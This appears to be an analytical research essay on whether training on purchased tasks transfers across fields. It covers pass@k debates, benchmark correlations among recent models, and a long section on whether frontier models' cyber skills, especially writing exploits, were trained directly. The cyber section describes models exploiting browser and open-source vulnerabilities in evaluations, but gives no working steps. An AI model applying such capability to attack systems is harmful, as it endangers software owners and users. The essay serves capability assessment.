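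Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did worse on these tests with the interpreter, averaging 38.7 percent compared with 44.7 percent without it. After training on mathematics alone, it averaged 53.2 percent with the interpreter. A model with 32 billion parameters went from 51.8 percent without the tool to 62.0 percent after training. Three other methods that trained 7-billion-parameter models to use code for mathematics produced averages between 48.9 and 52.1 percent, so the result does not depend on one training method.

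Much of what the model learned seems to be how to call the tool properly. Chen and colleagues rewarded valid tool calls separately from correct answers. The smaller model scored 73.6 percent on the varied questions with the full method, but 60.2 percent when they removed this two-part reward, about what it had scored without the tool before training.

However, the published comparisons do not include a model trained on the same mathematics without the interpreter. In GURU, training on mathematics without any tool raised the smaller model's science score by 5.2 points, so some of the gain that Chen and colleagues credit to the tool may be ordinary transfer from mathematics. Their gain was smallest on the science questions, where the score rose from 32.4 to 35.6 percent. A code interpreter helps with calculation but can't supply a missing fact about biology.

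### Does training teach new skills or bring out old ones?

Training can teach a model a new ability or make an existing one easier to use, and which of these happens partly determines whether the ability transfers. To investigate which has happened, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in a test. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, while pass@k with a large k shows roughly how many of the tasks the model can solve at all.

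Training can raise a model's pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in one attempt, while lowering its pass@64, the share it solves at least once in 64 attempts. For example, if an untrained model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@64 is 96 percent. If the trained model solves 60 of those tasks 80 percent of the time and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 48 percent, but its pass@64 falls to 60 percent. The untrained model scores higher once each model gets 18 or more attempts per task.

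Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained by reinforcement learning reached solutions the original models could already produce. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could add methods that the original model lacked.

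If they are right, a developer faces a choice between imitation, which can teach a model something new but tends to do more damage in other fields, and reinforcement learning, which does less damage but is limited to what the model could already do. Within those limits, reinforcement learning would also transfer easily, because many kinds of practice could bring out the same existing ability.

GURU supports this argument only in mathematics, and only for the smaller of its two models. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the untrained 32-billion-parameter model had still not caught up at 256. On zebra puzzles, a logic task, both trained models solved problems that the untrained models did not solve in the same number of attempts. The smaller trained model stopped improving at about 32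 attempts, while the larger kept improving up to 256.

Cheng and colleagues also found that part of the narrowing came from how they sampled answers. After training, a model's attempts tend to resemble one another, so extra attempts add little. Making its choice of words more random increased pass@k at large values of k. In their run, the score with many attempts dropped sharply during the first 160 steps and then slowly recovered, so someone running a short experiment could mistake a temporary narrowing for a permanent limit. They cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and others report that models trained for longer found methods the original model did not produce even with extensive sampling, especially in fields where the original model was weak.

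The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared. Its title answers the question Yue and colleagues had asked.

Pass@k is a weak test of what a model knows when it can guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that narrows these to 100 candidates and then guesses at random has a 47 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. The untrained model's success at large k may therefore include some problems it cannot solve except by luck. A full zebra puzzle is much harder to guess, so GURU's logic result is stronger evidence that training taught a new skill than its mathematics result is that the model already had the skill.

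The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. Reinforcement learning needs at least one success to reinforce, so in that sense it always starts from something the model can already do. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that some tasks a model never solves at first become learnable later. If a model learns to do reliably what it at first did only rarely, and then combines those skills, it can eventually solve problems that the original model would almost never have solved.

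The distinction often matters less to customers than to researchers. A lawyer who needs one correct contract gets little use from a model that writes it correctly once in 64 tries, because someone would have to read all 64 drafts to find it. Raising the success rate from 2 to 80 percent creates a useful product even if the model learned nothing new.

### When to expect transfer

A developer who buys 3,000 investment banking tasks that use spreadsheets and a folder of documents, and trains a model on them, can reasonably expect some improvement in management consulting. The two fields share tools and many operations, and the model's pretraining data probably includes plenty about both. GURU reports a comparable case with simulation and table tasks, which both require a model to track values through several steps. Training on simulation raised the smaller model's table score by 8.7 points,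 twice as much as training on any other outside field.

The same tasks would probably help little with a hospital's scheduling system that has its own commands and rules, which are not on the internet. The model would have little knowledge of the system for training to bring out, and habits learned from banking tasks could worsen its performance, as in the agent experiments. I expect the developer would need at least a small set of tasks from the hospital system.

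Even in consulting, the benefit would probably be greatest on routine work. On GURU's hardest tests, training on other fields usually produced a small fraction of the gain from training on the tested field. A developer that wants a model to do difficult work in a particular field therefore still has good reason to buy tasks from that field. It can make transfer more likely by varying the environments, keeping some easier tasks, and including a little practice from other fields in which it wants the model to stay capable.

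The controlled experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, short training runs, and mostly academic tests with a single correct answer. GURU's full runs went through their data only two or three times, and the main agent runs lasted 150 steps. None of the experiments tested whether training on a ten-hour banking project helps with a ten-hour legal one. The dependence on Qwen is also a problem, because its mathematics scores rise easily.

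It is also unclear whether transfer would be stronger or weaker in a leading commercial model. Transfer was stronger in GURU's larger model, so it might be stronger still in much larger ones. But a commercial model has already had extensive training in many fields, so it may have already made the easy gains from learning to use what it knows. The agent experiments started with a model that had already had some of this training, and they showed losses instead of gains.

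## How much of frontier progress comes from targeted data?

To measure directly how much targeted data contributes, a developer would have to train a leading model twice, once with a set of purchased tasks and once without. No developer has published such a comparison, so outsiders infer the answer from benchmark scores, what developers buy, and skills that appear unexpectedly.

Some people think progress is mostly general, so that whatever makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law. Others think it is largely the sum of many separate skills, each of which developers paid for data to teach. Both sides can accept that developers use enormous amounts of targeted data. They disagree about whether training on a law task mainly improves a model's legal work or improves nearly everything it does. If progress is general, models will keep gaining abilities even in fields where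 nobody has paid for data, whereas otherwise they will improve in a field only while someone pays for data in it.

### The case for general progress

The statistical argument comes from psychology. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a common factor, *g*, contributed to all their marks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models, treating 39 models as the pupils and 14 benchmarks as the subjects. He points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition means that abilities are correlated, so a model could do a thousand jobs and still not be general in Spearman's sense.

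Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor in models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and most were similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. So a model that answers science questions well also tends to be good at repairing software. Of the other components, only the second was larger than random data would produce, and only barely.

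A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The median was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Models also gain skills that their developers do not seem to have targeted. In April 2025, soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, users discovered that it could often work out where a photograph was taken by enlarging parts of the picture and reasoning from road markings, plants and buildings. There is no public sign that OpenAI bought training tasks for this. A likely explanation is that o3 combined knowledge of places from pretraining with step-by-step reasoning learned from other tasks. But outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI trained o3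 on this task directly, which would have been cheap because photographs with known locations are plentiful and the answers are easy to check.

A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a model must discover by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's September 2026 model, Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software. Even the lower score is hard to explain as memory of particular games, though it could reflect practice on many similar ones.

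### The case for purchased skills

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) infers from developers' spending that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Developers pay for models to practise using web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever need. Patel argues that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and answers aimed at "these precise capabilities".

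Developers sometimes reply that they only need enough of this training to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn from experience. Patel answers that developers also pay to teach models a consultant's skill at making slides, which such a researcher would not need.

This shows that developers want to sell models to consultants, but it doesn't show that transfer is weak. Suppose practice in other fields raises a model's success rate on consulting tasks from 20 to 50 percent, and buying consulting tasks raises it to 65. Most of the gain then comes from practice in other fields, but a developer would still pay for the last 15 points if they determine whether consultants subscribe.

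Patel also considers the objection that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at every company. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her a model could easily learn this. Patel agrees, but says it would not be worthwhile to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next small task.

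Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for the environment builder Mechanize in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, also think reinforcement learning on a few narrow tasks produces skills that fail outside the situations in training. But they predict that training across thousands of varied environments will change this, as training on enough varied text did for language. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a separate model for each language task, whereas GPT-3 could do many of them from a few examples.

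DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each took five minutes, a person working without a break would need about six years to solve them. By one estimate, for reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as pretraining, developers would need tasks that take roughly 10,000 years of human work.

Current purchases are probably well short of that. Even at Foody's figure of 50,000 tasks a month, a year's purchases would amount to only about 340 years of continuous work if each task took a professional five hours. Barnett and colleagues propose making up the difference with "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves identically. They doubt that even this would teach a model to manage people or plan outside software.

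Both halves of this argument favour buying more environments, which Mechanize sells, but academic researchers have made a similar case. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents trained on more tasks under the same rules remain brittle, and that developers should vary the rules themselves. *Corecraft*, Surge's study of its simulated company, offers some evidence that training in even one realistic environment improves performance elsewhere. After training there, an open model's pass rate on held-back tasks rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent. *Corecraft* also reports gains of 7.4 percent on a retail customer service test and 4.5 percent on a test of calling several software functions at once. The function-calling gain is better evidence of general skill, because retail customer service is very close to what the model had practised.

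Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, supports parts of both views in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). He describes models as "jagged" because they do brilliantly near fields where developers can check answers automatically and make childish mistakes elsewhere. He has lost trust in benchmarks because almost all of them are checkable tasks, so teams inevitably build training environments close to them. But he also thinks practice on mathematics and code puzzles gave models problem-solving strategies that nobody demonstrated, such as breaking a calculation into steps and going back after a mistake. He expects the large developers to produce models comparable to a capable college graduate, and other companies to turn these into specialists using their own private data.

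Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer reinforcement learning on models of similar size. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all its gains over 18 months came from post-training. If so, post-training must also explain why OpenAI's scores rose together in that period, since larger pretraining runs cannot. Either a general improvement in reasoning or many separate purchases of targeted data could have produced that rise.

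### Scores can rise together without transfer

A hypothetical developer has a model that starts with a score of 20 in each of code, law and medicine. Every 1,000 tasks the developer buys in a field raise the model's score in that field by five points, with no transfer to the other two. The table shows the total number of tasks bought by the end of each year and the resulting scores.

| Year | Code tasks | Law tasks | Medical tasks | Code score | Law score | Medical score |
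|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 2024 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 2025 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 2026 | 11,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 75 | 65 | 70 |

The correlation between any two columns of scores is at least 0.98, and in a principal component analysis a single factor, the developer's budget, would account for about 99 percent of the variation. A developer could get much the same scores by buying only code tasks, if its model improved at law and medicine entirely through transfer.

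Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs everything, with a "contingent" world, in which abilities are unrelated but developers work on each one because customers want them all. It says benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

Comparing models from different years makes the problem worse. One of the measures in the correlation study covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates raise its correlations. Comparing only models released in the same month would help but would not remove the effect of budgets, because a rich developer can outspend a poor one in every field at once.

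The method may also exaggerate the common factor slightly. Most models have no score on most tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five models with the most similar scores. A model with an unusual weakness on a test it was never given would therefore get a score typical of those five models.

The second component is small but informative. It gives positive weight to work with computers and office software, and negative weight to video and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the heavy spending on specialised data is stronger evidence.

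The weakness in mathematics did not last. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of the 83.0 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic may have bought mathematics tasks, or general improvement may have extended to the hardest problems. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing what Anthropic bought.

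### What uneven profiles show

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, each led on different tests, although Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave both an overall score of 53. This suggests that not all progress is general, because if it were, the better of two models should be better at everything.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in fields from software to hardware and media. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 short questions that experts wrote to be hard to look up. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of 50 professional tax assignments, where a model passes only if it meets at least 95 percent of the rubric.

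| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% | 52.0% | Run by Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | Published by OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | Published by OpenAI |
| Business workflows finished without a violation | 41.6% | 32.1% | Run by Artificial Analysis |
| Tax assignments | 4.8% | 9.6% | Run by Surge AI |

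OpenAI tested its own models, but its announcement does not make clear who ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench or Humanity's Last Exam. The two versions of the Terminal-Bench comparison differ by five points. With 66 tasks, a score near 55 percent has a standard error of about six points if the tasks are a sample of similar work, so neither version firmly establishes that Astra is better. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Astra at 56 percent on Terminal-Bench when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding program.

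The 7.8-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam is much too large to be chance, since the standard error with so many questions is only about one point, but it could still depend on the test conditions. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scores 63.8 percent with tools in OpenAI's table, but 55.5 percent on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses 2,158 questions without images. That 8.3-point difference for a single model is larger than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

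Differences in benchmark difficulty can also make progress look uneven. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports scores of 87.27 percent for Astra and 85.77 percent for Sol on that older version, so a buyer might conclude that OpenAI had barely improved its model. On version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis, Astra leads Sol by 59.1 to 39.9. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

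A simple model of test scores shows how much of this difficulty can explain. Suppose one ability a determines success on every task, and a test of difficulty d gives a score of

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

On this curve, Astra's lead on version 4.0 corresponds to an ability advantage of 0.78. The same advantage on version 2.1 should have put Astra at about 93 percent, compared with Sol's 85.8, but Vals AI measured 87.3. Perhaps about a tenth of the older tasks are faulty and almost no model can pass them, as with the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited, or the newer tasks may require something that OpenAI specifically trained for. The two pairs of scores fit both explanations equally well.

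If only one ability affected scores, two models would rank in the same order on every test, whatever its difficulty. Astra beats Fable 5.1 on business workflows but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam, so the scores must depend on at least two abilities or on differences in how the tests were run. A second ability need not come from purchased tasks, since Fable 5.1 might know more obscure facts because it is larger or because its bulk training text contained more science.

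Another apparent reversal may arise because one of the tests no longer distinguishes between models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8 percent on the coding test DeepSWE, almost level with Astra's 74.1, but only 19.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. All six models in OpenAI's table scored between 67 and 75 percent on DeepSWE, so Flash's uneven scores may not mean that it was trained more on one kind of coding than the other.

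A model sometimes scores lower because it does less work on each task. On a version of GDPval, the test based on 44 occupations, Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points below that of its predecessor, Sol, which means it would win about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60. OpenAI trained Astra to be efficient, and it may simply have stopped too early on these tasks. Astra's score on longer projects with thousands of files rose by about 90 points, which would be surprising if it had lost the underlying skill.

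The rankings also change quickly. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer Astra. If a specialised lead lasts less than three months, competitors can evidently reproduce whatever caused it. Data that anyone can buy would explain this, but general improvements also spread quickly between developers.

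### Practice on the test task

Benchmark comparisons can be misleading even when no developer cheats. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the effect of some models having practised the kind of task in a benchmark when others have not. This is different from contamination, where a model has seen the actual questions. A model that has practised on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice exam even if every question is new to it.

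Researchers compared older and newer open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored higher, which looked like progress in how developers build models. This advantage largely disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test. Some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in smaller ones after this fine-tuning.

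This supports the idea of purchased skills, since practice on the task had produced what looked like general improvement. But later work by some of the same researchers is evidence against it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) gave 61 models the same practice before each of 24 benchmarks. The model rankings then became much more consistent across benchmarks, and a single factor explained nearly all of the differences between models.

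These results suggest that a model's general capacity largely determines how much it gains from practice, while targeted data determines which tasks it practises. Both positions would then be partly right. Buying targeted data would not make a weak model excellent, but even a strong model would do badly at work it had never seen. The results come from open models tested mostly on short questions, so they may not hold for agents that spend hours on a project. Outsiders also cannot properly repeat the procedure on commercial models, because the developers control whether and how anyone else may train them.

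### An experiment that would separate the two positions

Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no model has been trained to do, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual. For example, OpenAI reports that Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and Astra 0.84 on a test of reading printed music for string quartets. That gain is much larger than Astra's general improvement. OpenAI may have bought data for this task, which few people would expect, or Astra's ability to see small details may have passed some threshold. Epoch AI adds that people pay more attention to new tests when the best models do badly on them, so the tests that become well known are not a fair sample.

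A developer could settle the matter much more convincingly by leaving out one field. It would take one pretrained model and put two copies through the full post-training programme. One copy would get everything, while the other would get no purchased law tasks and an equal amount of extra training in other fields. People who had sold nothing to the developer would then test both on new legal work. The share of the improvement that did not depend on law tasks is

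T = (s₀ − b) / (s₁ − b)

where b is the score before post-training, s₁ is the score of the copy with law tasks and s₀ is the score of the copy without them. In the invented example, b is 20 and s₁ is 65. Since there is no transfer, s₀ would stay at 20 and T would be 0. If the copy without law tasks instead reached 56, T would be 0.8, and most of the improvement in law would have come from elsewhere.

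The developer would have to repeat the comparison for several fields, including some that are rare in bulk text, because the controlled experiments on small models found far more transfer to mathematics than to logic puzzles. It would also have to say exactly what it removed, since a banking task may require the model to read contracts. If the developer had already used legal tasks in midtraining, both copies would start with some of the training the experiment is supposed to remove.

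The results would be most useful if the developer then had both copies practise on the same 100 law tasks and tested them again. If the gap closed, the thousands of tasks the developer had bought would mostly have taught the model the form of legal work, which a customer could teach it cheaply. If the gap remained, the bought tasks would have taught the model something that practice in other fields had not.

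## Were recent models' cyber skills trained directly or a by-product?

Nobody has published an experiment that left one field out of a leading model's training, but cybersecurity offers a rough substitute. For several models, developers have said whether they trained specifically for cyber skills, and the models' scores are public. Outsiders can't check these statements directly, but they can check whether the scores fit them. Some of the scores come from independent testers.

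A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a program that uses it, for instance to read a file the attacker shouldn't have access to. Finding a vulnerability, patching it (repairing the code) and exploiting it are separate skills. Defenders mainly need the first two, though they also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

### What developers have said

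Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the cyber skills of the company's earlier models as "byproducts" of developing generally useful assistants. The company no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone, so for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a small research team worked on improving the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

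Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of exercises from *capture-the-flag* competitions, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Given ten attempts at each exercise, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also had a higher success rate with one attempt than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released only two months earlier, had with ten.

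These exercises test how well a model can break into systems, a skill the team says it did not train. Either practice at defence also improved offence, or Sonnet 4.5 was a better model overall. The comparison doesn't show which, because Sonnet 4.5 differed from Opus 4.1 in much more than its security training.

OpenAI's account at the end of that year was closer to Anthropic's original one. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that general improvements in its models had also led to jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. Scores on its professional capture-the-flag exercises had risen sharply with GPT-5-Codex, again with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again with GPT-5.2-Codex.

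In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described the model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If three earlier models' cyber skills had jumped without such training, one might expect a larger jump in the first model to receive it.

The published results don't clearly show whether recent models' cyber skills were trained directly or were a by-product. Cybersecurity does not stand out among the fields that improved. The newer model's launch page reports a capture-the-flag score of 77.6 percent, up 10.2 points from GPT-5.2-Codex's 67.4 percent. Scores rose more on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 (13.3 points) and on a test of operating a desktop computer (26.5 points).

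OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published the same day, reports no material change in peak performance on the professional exercises. The system card and the launch page may use different measures. In the system card, OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, but the launch page does not give the number of attempts. If the launch figure is for a single attempt, direct training may have made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new exercises.

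On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and its predecessor scored 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. The model had no access to the applications' source code, so if the training consisted of reading code to find flaws, the scores would reflect only part of its effect.

OpenAI still treated the model as having "High" cyber capability, a level at which it applies extra safeguards. It had no definitive evidence of that capability, but took the precaution because the model passed all of OpenAI's warning thresholds for the first time.

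Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because the model could exploit vulnerabilities in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said make a model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

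Anthropic's statements about its later models vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, describes the training data as public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which could cover almost anything. For the smaller Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that any cyber skill probably came from general capabilities. Anthropic made its firmest denial in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, where it said it did not deliberately train the model on any cybersecurity tasks.

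### How far Mythos Preview moved

A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, using flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and made partial progress 29 more times. Mozilla had already patched these flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

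The same researchers ran models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause at each one on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15.

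All of these figures come from Anthropic, although academic groups built ExploitGym. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

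Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly better at writing exploits, partly because several older tests were too easy to separate the two models.

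It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose to 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools.

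The leap therefore came mostly in exploitation, the skill Anthropic said it had avoided training in Sonnet 4.5. The model was already strong at finding and patching flaws, which Anthropic had trained. The earlier training may explain this difference, or it may be that any model would learn exploitation later, because exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it.

Epoch AI also reports that some testers had an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through training, and that its cyber ability was very close to that of GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. The early checkpoint could already carry out long tasks with tools, so it had probably finished pretraining. If so, a good part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 appeared during post-training, where developers concentrate their purchased tasks and environments. Model size would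 then explain less of the lead, though the post-training could have consisted entirely of ordinary programming rather than cyber tasks.

Mythos Preview also seems to have been further ahead of trend in cybersecurity than in general capability. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was on the company's established trend in overall capability and slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. Mythos Preview could therefore have been at most about two months ahead of that trend. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it was 7 months ahead in cybersecurity. The comparison is rough because the two trends use different tests and perhaps different models, but it suggests that something raised cyber skill faster than general ability.

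### The argument for direct training

Some outsiders suspect that Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic seriously trained, with reinforcement learning, to attack and defend software. Their argument is speculative, and they do not claim to know what Anthropic did.

One argument that the cyber skills were trained directly is that Mythos Preview's gains were uneven. It improved enormously in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other fields. Larger pretraining runs usually bring broad and fairly modest improvement, whereas developers typically get a sharp rise in one field when they build training environments for it, as happened with competition mathematics and later with software repair.

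Cybersecurity is also almost ideal for this kind of training. There are a great many different open-source programs to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. In ExploitGym, for example, the model has to retrieve a secret that the test creates new each time. Automatic tools can also confirm many flaws very accurately. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found with the help of such a tool, all of them were real.

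Anthropic had little left to build before it could train cyber skills directly. It already ran large numbers of coding environments and had spent years testing its models' cyber abilities for safety reasons. Turning a test into a training environment mostly requires more tasks of the same form, which a company with the software, graders and staff already in place could produce quickly.

Experiments on open models show that direct training works. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 public capture-the-flag challenges into environments that a model can run. They fine-tuned open models on just 486 successful recorded sessions. Scores on three sets of similar exercises rose by up to 11.6 percentage points, and the best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9 percent on a single try.

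So a developer can buy some cyber skill cheaply. Developers usually pay at most $2,000 for a task, so 486 tasks would cost less than $1 million, and the challenges in this case were free. But these exercises are far easier than exploiting a modern browser, and imitating successful sessions is a different method from the reinforcement learning that the sceptics have in mind. A more relevant comparison for Mythos Preview would be to train one copy of a model on security exercises and another on the same number of ordinary software repairs. If the second copy gained nearly as much cyber skill, the by-product account would look much stronger.

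If the sceptics are right that training environments matter more than model size, other developers should be able to bring existing open models to about the level of Mythos Preview within a year or so. Their success would prove that direct training is sufficient, but not that Anthropic used it.

The weakest step in the argument is the first, which infers direct training from a sharp rise in cyber skill. OpenAI reported three sharp rises before the first model it says it trained to find vulnerabilities, and no obvious extra rise with that model. If cyber skill grows out of coding skill, one would also expect gains to be largest in cybersecurity and next largest in software engineering.

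Fixing bugs and exploiting them involve much of the same work. In the hotel booking program from the first section, someone who wants to repair the missing night and someone who wants to stay for free would both start by reading the code, guessing where the dates go wrong, and running the program to check the guess. A model that has practised this on thousands of repairs has practised much of what an attacker does. Pretraining also supplies plenty of code and writing about code, which is one of the conditions under which practice in one field tends to help in another.

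### How a threshold exaggerates a jump

An exploit usually requires several steps to succeed in order, and most tests give full credit only if all of them do. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. If an exploit has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, its chance of finishing is pⁿ.

The table applies this to Anthropic's Firefox test. The ten equally difficult stages are invented. The success rates are Anthropic's and come from 250 attempts per model, except for Opus 4.6, which took an earlier version of the test.

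| Model | Complete exploits | Implied success at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% or less | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 78% |
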